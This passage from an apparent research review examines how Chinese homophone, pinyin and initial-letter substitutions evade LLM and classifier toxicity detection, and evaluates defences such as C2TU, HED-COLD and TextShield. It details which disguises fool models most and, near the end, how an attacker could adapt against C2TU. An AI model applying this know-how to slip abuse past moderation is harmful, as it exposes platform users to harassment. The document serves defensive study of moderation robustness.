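Homophones were the most damaging of CNTP's eight kinds of change for every model except Qwen2.5-7B, which did slightly worse on initials. The human annotators, however, found homophones easier to read than initials. Homophones may mislead models more because the substituted characters have meanings of their own, while letters don't suggest a false meaning in the same way. For example, GPT-4o found nothing toxic in a sentence that called someone a 韩箭 (Hán jiàn, "Korean arrow"), which stood for 汉奸 (hànjiān, traitor).

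Two models caught more toxic sentences in full pinyin than in the original spelling. Yang and colleagues suggest that the change made the models more sensitive to harmful content. The models may also have treated Latin letters in a Chinese sentence as suspicious in themselves. CNTP can't separate these explanations because the program altered only toxic sentences, so a model that flagged every odd spelling would have a perfect detection rate.

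CNTP's F1 scores, which are meant to account for false alarms, don't fit the paper's other results. GPT-4o-mini caught 85.5% of the original toxic sentences and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the 2,696 harmless ones, which implies an F1 of about 0.91. Using the model's average detection rate on the altered sentences instead gives about 0.80, but the paper reports 0.60.

### Disguises that people invented

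Guo and colleagues collected 500 RedNote posts in which real users had disguised words, and half of the posts are harmless. One offensive post replaces 废物 (fèiwù, "good-for-nothing") with 沸物 (fèiwù, "boiling thing"), and a harmless one replaces 理解 (lǐjiě, "understand") with 李姐 (Lǐ jiě, "Sister Li").

In the standard prompt, the researchers warned the model that the text might contain homophones and asked for a label. In a second prompt, they also asked it to reason step by step before giving the label. They used neither prompt with o3-mini and QwQ-32B, which already reason before answering.

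| Model | Offensive posts caught: standard prompt | Offensive posts caught: step-by-step prompt | Harmless posts flagged: standard prompt | Harmless posts flagged: step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 37.2% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama3.3-70B | 47.2% | 41.6% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 36.8% | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 52.4% | 40.4% | 14.8% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.8% | 47.2% | 15.2% | 6.0% |

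With their own prompt, o3-mini caught 54.4% of the offensive posts and QwQ-32B caught 57.2%. They flagged 7.6% and 13.6% of the harmless ones.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning made all five models miss more insults. One post disguised an insult as a sentence about a building sheltered from the wind. GPT-4o checked for homophones in its written reasoning, found none and judged the literal sentence. Reasoning doesn't help if the model hasn't recovered the intended words. But the three Qwen models also raised fewer false alarms, so part of the effect may come from a higher threshold for calling anything offensive.

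Guo and colleagues emphasize that the best F1, from o3-mini, was only 0.672. This F1 covers only the offensive label, and a program that flagged all 500 posts would score 0.667. Such a program would be useless, whereas o3-mini labelled 73.4% of the posts correctly. The detection and false-alarm rates therefore show performance more clearly than F1.

The same caution applies to the results for each form of substitution. For each row, the table compares the F1 scores of three of the models with the F1 that a program would get by flagging everything. The Qwen2.5 results are from the standard prompt.

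| Disguise | Offensive posts / all posts | Flag everything | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 169 / 352 | 0.649 | 0.528 | 0.574 | 0.593 |
| Letters | 50 / 87 | 0.730 | 0.832 | 0.891 | 0.842 |
| Digits | 13 / 32 | 0.578 | 0.769 | 0.741 | 0.815 |
| Mixtures | 18 / 29 | 0.766 | 0.733 | 0.875 | 0.710 |
| Exact homophones, in any form | 39 / 130 | 0.462 | 0.521 | 0.485 | 0.580 |
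| Near-homophones, in any form | 211 / 370 | 0.726 | 0.649 | 0.710 | 0.690 |

Replaced characters were clearly harder to recognise than letters, which agrees with CNTP. The rows for digits and mixtures contain too few offensive posts to support a firm conclusion.

Exact homophones seem harder for the models than near-homophones, although they preserve more of the sound. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of exact homophones. A more direct explanation is that only 30% of the posts with exact homophones were offensive, compared with 57% of those with near-homophones. A lower share of offensive posts reduces F1 even if a model is equally good at telling offensive posts from non-offensive ones.

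Initials greatly reduced performance in CNTP, but RedNote posts with letters were the easiest for these models. The letters in those posts include full spellings as well as abbreviations. Real users also tend to choose abbreviations that others know, which are likely to be in a model's training data, whereas CNTP's program abbreviated whatever toxic word it found.

### Why GPT-4o lost so much more in one test

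GPT-4o's macro F1 fell by 0.069 in ToxiCloakCN, while its detection rate fell by 32 percentage points in CNTP. Both tests used Chinese prompts and posts from the same collection, with roughly 30% of the characters altered, so the gap must come from other differences.

The use of macro F1 as the measure explains some of it. Suppose a classifier catches 80 of 100 offensive texts and wrongly flags 20 of 100 inoffensive ones, which gives a macro F1 of 0.80. If it then catches only 66, with the same number of false alarms, its macro F1 is 0.73. A fall of about 0.07 can therefore mean that the detection rate dropped by 14 percentage points. The real drop in ToxiCloakCN may have been larger or smaller, because the program also altered the inoffensive sentences, which may have changed the number of false alarms.

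The choice of characters probably explains much of the remaining difference between the two results. CNTP's program always changed the toxic words, whereas ToxiCloakCN's program changed whatever the dictionary contained, so it could leave an insult intact while altering the words around it. Someone trying to hide an insult would do what CNTP's program does, so its result is the better guide to a deliberate attack.

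CNTP is also artificial because its program accepts any character with a suitable sound, while people reuse spellings that their readers know. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem, but their posts have no versions in normal spelling. GPT-4o's 43.6% therefore doesn't measure how much the disguise reduced the model's performance. Some of the posts GPT-4o missed might have been hard to judge in any spelling.

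### What the prompt changes

Yang and colleagues repeated the whole test with an English translation of the prompt. The table shows the detection rates averaged over the nine models.

| Prompt | Original text | Homophones | Pinyin initials | Full pinyin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.2% | 51.3% | 56.5% | 79.4% |
| English | 80.8% | 37.8% | 44.7% | 66.1% |

The English prompt reduced detection by five percentage points on the original sentences and by 12 to 14 points on the three kinds of disguised text. GPT-4o's detection of homophones fell from 49.0% to 20.9%. An instruction in Chinese may lead a model to consider more Chinese readings of a strange string, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

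All nine models caught more homophones with the Chinese prompt. In Yang and colleagues' table, F1 was also higher with it for six models, but lower for GPT-4o-mini and GLM-4-Air and tied for Qwen-turbo, although their text states that it was higher for every model. In ToxiCloakCN, Chinese prompts also worked better for all four language models when they received only the sentence. GPT-4o's macro F1 on homophones was 0.727 with the Chinese prompt and 0.709 with the English one.

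The prompt's wording may also have lowered the detection rates, especially for initials, which were harder to read. Yang and colleagues told the models to mark a sentence as non-toxic if its meaning was unclear and it contained no insult or discrimination, so a model that couldn't decode a word was following instructions when it answered 0.

As a partial check, the researchers tried a shorter prompt, without the clause about unclear meaning, on three models in both languages. If the clause had been suppressing detection of homophones, removing it should have raised detection, but detection fell in five of the six cases. For initials, it rose in three of the six. The shorter prompt also dropped the definition of toxicity, so the check can't isolate the clause's effect.

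A model's ranking can depend heavily on the prompt. Qwen-turbo was the best model in the main test, but with the shorter Chinese prompt its detection of homophones fell from 68.1% to 26.0%, below GPT-4o-mini's. Its detection of toxic words in traditional characters also fell, from 94.9% to 53.7%, although that disguise had hardly mattered before. The shorter prompt probably made Qwen-turbo more lenient in general.

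### Does adding pinyin help?

Adding the pinyin of a sentence to the prompt should help a model identify how the characters sound, since 辣鸡 and 垃圾 are both written "la ji" without tones.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that this made every model worse at judging sentences with homophones, but in their table GPT-4o's macro F1 on those sentences rose from 0.727 to 0.741 with Chinese prompts and from 0.709 to 0.719 with English ones. The three smaller models lost 0.018 to 0.028 with Chinese prompts and hardly changed with English ones.

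GPT-4o's apparent gain from adding pinyin may be partly chance. Xiao and colleagues expected a sentence and its altered version to have the same pinyin, and the smaller models scored exactly the same on both when they received pinyin alone. GPT-4o's two pinyin-only scores differed by 0.018 with the Chinese prompt and 0.029 with the English one. If the inputs were identical, GPT-4o's scores can vary by more than that gain even when the input stays the same.

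GPT-4o also seems to have learned little from the altered characters beyond their sound. With the Chinese prompt, it scored 0.723 when given only the pinyin and 0.727 when given only the characters.

Guo and colleagues found a clearer benefit on the RedNote posts. With tone-free pinyin, GPT-4o caught 125 of the 250 offensive posts, up from 109, while its false alarms rose from six to nine. Qwen2.5-32B caught 14 more offensive posts and raised two more false alarms. The standard prompt's warning about homophones can't explain the improvement, because the pinyin prompt did not include it. Still, these are small changes on a small collection, and GPT-4o still missed half of the offensive posts.

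Adding pinyin can make a model worse at classifying undisguised text. The RedNote posts can't show this because every one of them contains a substitution. On the original sentences in ToxiCloakCN, adding pinyin lowered GPT-4o's macro F1 with the Chinese prompt from 0.796 to 0.763, a loss more than twice the gain on homophones. If the scores combine roughly in proportion to the number of posts, pinyin would improve the overall result only if at least about 70% of posts were disguised. In the *MTTM* study, only 8% of toxic texts were disguised. A platform would do better to add pinyin only to posts that already look suspicious.

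### Knowing a sound and using it

When Yue and colleagues asked language models to write the pinyin of single characters, the models generally did better than people, so the failures above don't mean that the models can't pronounce Chinese. The models had difficulty when they had to go from a sound to another word.

One task gave people and models a meaningless string, such as 仁截帝聆, and asked for the idiom that sounds the same. People found nearly all the answers, while the models often failed. In a second task, which used puns, every model identified the punning word more than 90% of the time but recovered the word behind it much less often. The models could tell from the meaning of the sentence that something was odd without working out what the writer meant.

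The human results come from only three students, and the models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2024 and 2025. But the tasks contain no toxic content, so a model's tendency to avoid calling text offensive can't explain its mistakes. *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models* (2026) is a larger test of whether models can identify characters that sound alike, with 38,183 pairs of test items, but it doesn't measure moderation either.

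### Tests of newer models

Some tests cover newer models, but they mix sound with other disguises or measure something other than toxicity. *Exploring the Capability Boundaries of LLMs in Mastering of Chinese Chouxiang Language* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a slang that combines homophones, emoji and visual jokes. For example, 主包 (zhǔbāo) stands for 主播 (zhǔbō, streamer). GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and Qwen3-Max correctly classified 66% to 75% of texts as toxic or non-toxic.

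The same models picked the right meaning from a list for 75% to 94% of the texts, but translated only 35% to 45% of them into standard Chinese without losing meaning. The list gave them possible answers to check, which a moderation system doesn't have.

Wan and colleagues report separate results for substitutions based on sound, although their reviews are mostly about food and service. They gave DeepSeek-V3.2 definitions and examples of each kind of coded language, then asked which kinds a review contained. Its F1 was 0.59 for homophones that don't form a real expression, such as 灰常, 0.51 for pinyin and other phonetic symbols, and 0.47 for homophones that form a real expression, such as 炒鸡.

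*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the best toxicity test of 2026 models, disguises text by shape instead of sound. It splits characters into their parts or replaces those parts with lookalike symbols from other scripts. It tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, the share of harmful texts that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, or by 12.5 points when the changes covered the whole text. In CNTP, splitting the toxic words lowered the older models' scores by an average of 17 points. The newer models may therefore be better at detecting such text, but the two tests used different texts and prompts.

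*SinoGlyphBench* also supports the idea that the choice of characters matters. Altering only the words that determined the label reduced accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for altering only the words around them. When the researchers split characters throughout a text, results varied widely between models, with Gemini 3.1 Pro keeping 98% of its originally correct decisions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 keeping 63%. If models differ as much on homophones, an average across several models would be a poor guide to the performance of the one a platform uses.

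## Can a defender reverse the substitutions without flagging ordinary text?

A defender can partly reverse the substitutions without flagging ordinary text. In one test, a program called C2TU correctly restored 64% of disguised characters and wrongly changed about two in every 1,000 ordinary ones. But it can restore only words already on its list. Training a classifier on disguised text also helps, though it can cause false alarms. After learning from ten examples, GPT-4o-mini caught nearly every toxic text with pinyin initials but also flagged 31% of harmless texts.

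A detection rate is therefore of little use without the false alarm rate. For a program that restores words, recall is the share of disguised characters that it restores correctly. Precision is the share of its changes that are correct, so it falls when the program changes ordinary characters by mistake.

### Matching by sound, then checking the sentence

The first stage of C2TU, a program by Ma and colleagues, compares text with a list of toxic words by sound, ignoring tone and the difference between commonly confused sounds such as n and ng. It wrongly matches some ordinary words to toxic ones, such as 干净 (clean) to 杠精 (troll) and 讲 (jiǎng, speak) to 贱 (jiàn, worthless). *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) notes that platforms usually use word-list methods only as a quick first filter or to prepare text for another model.

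The second stage uses a language model to decide which matches to accept:

1. For each match, put the listed word into the sentence in place of the characters that are there.
2. Calculate how likely the language model finds the sentence with and without the change.
3. Make the one change that raises the likelihood most.
4. Score the remaining matches again in the new sentence, and stop when no change makes it likelier.

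If *X* is the current sentence and *X′* is the sentence with the listed word, the program considers the change only if

*log P(X′) − log P(X) > 0*

Replacing 干净 with 杠精 in 房间很干净 ("the room is very clean") would produce "the room is very troll". A language model should assign that a much lower probability, so the program should keep 干净. In 这家店的东西真是辣鸡 ("the things in this shop are really spicy chicken"), 垃圾 ("rubbish") fits better, so the program should restore it. But it should leave 辣鸡 unchanged in a sentence that calls the spicy chicken delicious.

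The program compares whole sentences because a large language model normally predicts each word only from the words before it, which would ignore useful clues later in the sentence. The probability of a word given everything around it equals the probability of the whole sentence divided by the probability of the surrounding words. The surrounding words are the same in both sentences, so the divisor cancels out and comparing the whole-sentence probabilities is enough. Ma and colleagues also built a version of the program that uses BERT, which hides one character at a time and predicts it from the characters on both sides.

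The program makes one change at a time because each restored word can help it identify the next. A version that made all the changes at once did worse. Making one change at a time takes more computation. Ten matches can require up to 55 comparisons, since the program scores ten in the first round, nine in the second and so on.

The filter may have trouble reversing the most common substitutions. Ma and colleagues say that people on social media use 辣鸡 even more often than 垃圾. A language model trained on such posts might therefore assign 辣鸡 a higher probability and leave it in place.

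### What the filter gains and loses

Ma and colleagues tested C2TU on the homophone part of ToxiCloakCN, which Xiao and colleagues had used to test language models, and on COLD, a collection of posts about race, gender and region. The table gives the results for restoring individual characters with a seven-billion-parameter language model as the filter.

| Method | ToxiCloakCN: precision | ToxiCloakCN: recall | COLD: precision | COLD: recall |
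|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching alone | 9.7% | 77.8% | 85.8% | 89.1% |
| Matching and filter | 90.4% | 64.1% | 99.7% | 87.7% |

About 26 of every 1,000 characters in ToxiCloakCN were disguised. Matching alone restored 20 of them but also changed 187 ordinary characters, which would make most posts unreadable. With the filter, the program restored 17 and changed only two ordinary characters. The BERT version needed less compute but was less accurate, with 83.0% precision and 54.5% recall.

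These precision figures leave out disguised characters that the program changed to the wrong word. Counting these errors would lower the 90.4% figure to about 85%. In one case, 女生 (nǚshēng, girl) was disguised as 女省. The character 省 is usually read shěng but can also be read xǐng, so the program changed 女省 to 女性 (nǚxìng, woman). That mistake hardly affects the meaning, but others could.

Matching alone did much better on COLD, partly because its word list was shorter (115 words compared with 387) and consisted of the search terms used to collect its posts. A platform with a long list would probably get results closer to those for ToxiCloakCN.

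A stricter measure counts a sentence as correct only if the program restores every disguised character and changes nothing else. On ToxiCloakCN, matching alone got 6% of sentences right, and adding the filter raised this to 81%. GPT-4o got 25% right when prompted to correct disguised words, but the comparison favours C2TU because GPT-4o didn't receive the word list.

More importantly, the tests also favour C2TU because Ma and colleagues disguised words from essentially the same lists that the program used to find them. A real platform never has a complete list of the words people will disguise. The disguises were also sparse, and more of them per sentence would leave the filter with less intact text to judge from. Xiao and colleagues describe replacing 30% of the characters in ToxiCloakCN, but Ma and colleagues' counts imply less than 3%, so Ma and colleagues probably used a different version.

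Three people, who could see the original sentences and the word list, checked the program's results for 200 ToxiCloakCN sentences. For 178 of these (89%), at least two of the three found no remaining disguise. They were asked to look for remaining disguises, so the 89% doesn't measure how often the program damaged ordinary words.

The sound graph's limited range of characters was easy to fix. When Ma and colleagues built a larger graph of 20,992 characters, the F1 for restoring whole sentences fell only from 0.700 to 0.684. The filter apparently rejected most of the false matches that the extra characters added.

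Even so, Ma and colleagues think a person should check every post that such a system flags. That is far more practical than reviewing every sound match, which, according to the 2015 estimate, would have overwhelmed Weibo.

### Training on disguised text

A defender can also train a classifier to recognize disguised text without restoring it first. Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chinese Offensive Language Detection with Homophonic Perturbation*, built a training dataset called HED-COLD. They took 10,000 sentences from COLD, about half of them offensive. They altered both the offensive and the inoffensive sentences so that a classifier can't learn to treat every odd spelling as an insult.

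The replacements came from the first three suggestions of Google's input software, so they resemble what people type. For example, 废物 (fèiwù, good-for-nothing) could become 飞舞 (fēiwǔ, flutter). Some suggestions came from a typing method based on the shape of characters, so the collection isn't limited to substitutions based on sound. The researchers also rearranged some sentences and used a language model to discard those whose meaning had changed too much. In a sample they checked by hand, about 96% of the remaining sentences kept their meaning and tone.

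Wu and colleagues trained classifiers on 25,726 ordinary sentences from COLD, with and without 7,000 altered ones. The table shows how adding the altered sentences affected two BERT-family classifiers. Precision and recall here refer to texts flagged as offensive, not to restored characters.

| Classifier and test text | Precision: without → with | Recall: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 72.3% → 73.4% | 86.8% → 86.4% |
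| BERT, altered | 72.4% → 80.5% | 83.5% → 80.3% |
| Chinese RoBERTa, ordinary | 73.7% → 80.2% | 86.5% → 78.4% |
| Chinese RoBERTa, altered | 74.2% → 78.5% | 81.4% → 80.5% |

The extra training made both classifiers more accurate overall, mainly by reducing false alarms. It did not help them catch more disguised insults, and RoBERTa missed noticeably more offensive texts in ordinary spelling.

The language model Qwen2.5-7B gained much more. Its accuracy rose from 72.3% to 85.8% on altered text and from 73.5% to 82.7% on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues emphasize a rise in F1 on altered text from 0.653 to 0.876, but the two scores probably refer to different labels. The share of offensive texts in the test set, calculated from precision, recall and accuracy, is about 40% using the scores of the BERT-type classifiers and of Qwen before the extra training, but about 60% using Qwen's scores afterwards.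 The simplest explanation is that the later scores are for the inoffensive label.

If so, the extra training raised Qwen's detection rate on altered text from 66% to about 88% and lowered its false alarm rate on inoffensive texts from about 24% to 16%. F1 for the offensive label would be about 0.83. This is still a large improvement, but with that many false alarms a platform could hardly remove posts automatically.

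The homophones may explain only part of the improvement. The full training raised Qwen's accuracy on altered text from 72.3% to 85.8%, but a version without word replacement still reached 80.2%, more than half of the gain. Additional examples of any kind may have helped.

ToxiCloakCN is a more independent test because other researchers created its disguises. The table compares macro F1 before and after the extra training. The last column gives the scores that Xiao and colleagues reported for the same models without the extra training.

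| Model | Ordinary text | Homophones | Homophones without extra training, Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLDetector | 0.625 → 0.647 | 0.566 → 0.658 | 0.582 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.689 → 0.693 | 0.599 → 0.702 | 0.666 |
| Mistral | 0.691 → 0.704 | 0.547 → 0.718 | 0.669 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.700 → 0.712 | 0.650 → 0.719 | 0.669 |

Every model improved on disguised text without losing accuracy on ordinary text. The size of the gain is less certain, because the starting scores match those of Xiao and colleagues on ordinary text but are lower on homophones, especially for Mistral. Mistral's gain is 0.171 as reported, but only 0.049 if measured from Xiao and colleagues' score.

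### Ten examples can do more harm than good

Collecting thousands of altered sentences takes a lot of work, so Yang and colleagues tried easier methods on their benchmark, CNTP. They tested only split characters, pinyin initials and emoji, so the results don't apply directly to homophones or full pinyin.

The first method added ten examples of each kind of disguise to the prompt, with labels and short explanations. The second prompted the model to look for signs of toxicity, restore any disguised words and then judge the restored sentence. The third, fine-tuning, trained the model further. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini.

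| Method | Toxic texts with initials caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 50.5% | 2.7% |
| Ten examples of each kind in the prompt | 92.5% | 4.0% |
| Prompt to restore, then judge | 93.6% | 3.2% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 examples | 98.6% | 30.6% |
| Fine-tuning on 40 examples | 99.2% | 31.3% |

Fine-tuning caught slightly more toxic texts than the two prompts did, but it produced about eight to ten times as many false alarms. One was a post whose writer admired someone for running five kilometres a day and joked that their own legs would break.

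The difference matters even more on a platform where disguised insults are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 posts are toxic and disguised with initials, and the rest are harmless. At the rates in the table, the original prompt would catch 505 toxic posts and flag about 2,700 harmless ones. The prompt to restore and then judge would catch 936 and flag about 3,100. Fine-tuning on ten examples would catch 986 but flag about 30,300 harmless posts. Only 3% of its flagged posts would be toxic, compared with 23% for the prompt that restores the text first.

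Yang and colleagues don't report how many of the fine-tuning examples were harmless. All the altered sentences in CNTP are toxic, so the model may have learned mainly to answer "toxic" more often. Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 40 didn't solve the problem. HED-COLD suggests that a larger, balanced set can solve it, although that experiment used different models and disguises.

The simpler methods also produced correct labels for texts that the model had misread. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini read 猴 (monkey) as 狗 (dog) in a sentence with split characters but still recognized an insult. It misinterpreted 60% of the texts with initials that the researchers checked. Prompting it to restore the original text first reduced this to 39%. These percentages are rough because each seems to come from only 20 to 30 answers.

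This success seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' finding that step-by-step reasoning made models miss more insults on RedNote. But the CNTP prompt named the kinds of disguise and gave examples, while the RedNote prompt did not, so the CNTP result may depend on knowing in advance which disguises to expect. The false-alarm rate would also probably be higher on a real platform, because CNTP has no altered harmless sentences to test how often a model flags innocent wordplay.

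### Earlier defences

One of the first ideas was to add pronunciation information to the classifier. When Zhang and colleagues tried this in 2020, it lowered the success rate of Argot's sound-based attacks by less than five percentage points.

TextShield, the defence Li and colleagues published the same year, did much better by combining two methods. A corrector, trained on two million pairs of altered and original sentences for each task, first translates disguised text into normal Chinese. The classifier then receives three sets of numbers for each character, representing its meaning, shape and sound.

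For abuse detection with a convolutional network, the automated attack succeeded 86% of the time without a defence. The character information alone reduced this to 62–69%, the corrector alone to 38%, and the two together to 22–24%. Across both tasks and classifiers, the combined defence kept the attack's success rate to 22–34%, while accuracy on ordinary posts fell by no more than two percentage points.

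The corrector was poor at reversing homophones. It fixed over 60% of inserted characters in real users' posts, but fewer than 20% of same-sound replacements in abusive posts and fewer than 30% in pornographic ones. The complete system still caught 85% to 94% of the disguised posts. Li and colleagues explain that correcting one or two words is often enough, since the classifier can use sound and context to handle the rest.

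Ordinary spelling correctors work poorly as a defense. One free program reduced the convolutional network's accuracy on undisguised abuse-detection posts from 88% to 84% because it changed some toxic words as if they were typing errors. It also moved the disguised posts further from their original wording.

### What remains hard

Any method that depends on a word list will miss new slang. Ma and colleagues point out that characters and their sounds change slowly, while toxic vocabulary changes quickly. The sound graph can therefore stay useful for years, but someone must keep adding words to the list. Each new word also produces false matches that the filter must reject.

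Initials are hard to reverse because many words share them. A pinyin syllable can begin with 23 letters, so there are only 529 possible pairs of initials, compared with about 175,000 pairs of tone-free syllables. If a list had 1,000 two-character toxic words and their initials were spread at random, about 85% of all letter pairs would match at least one word. In practice some pairs are much more common than others, but a defender would still have to rely almost entirely on context to tell whether "sr" stands for "birthday" or "killing".

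C2TU can't match full pinyin either. A defender could convert pinyin back into characters first, but this could misread English words such as "she" and "long", which are also valid pinyin. Altered spellings such as "she.ng ri" require another step to restore the pinyin. Li and colleagues propose this step but didn't test it.

A defence may also be much weaker against attackers who can test new disguises on it. When Li and colleagues reused texts that had fooled the undefended classifiers, 7–12% got past the full TextShield defence. The rate rose to 22–34% when the attack could query the defended system and adjust its changes.

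An attacker can also combine disguised words with indirect insults. *Harder to Defend* (2026) reports that such texts got past seven Chinese toxicity detectors 69.5% of the time on average. Restoring the spelling would not be enough to catch them, because the restored sentence might contain no openly toxic word.

Neither Ma and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested an attacker who adapts to their defence. An obvious approach against C2TU would be to choose homophones that form a natural sentence, so that the language model doesn't rate the toxic word as a better fit. But readers may also take such a sentence literally and miss the hidden message, which would limit the attack.
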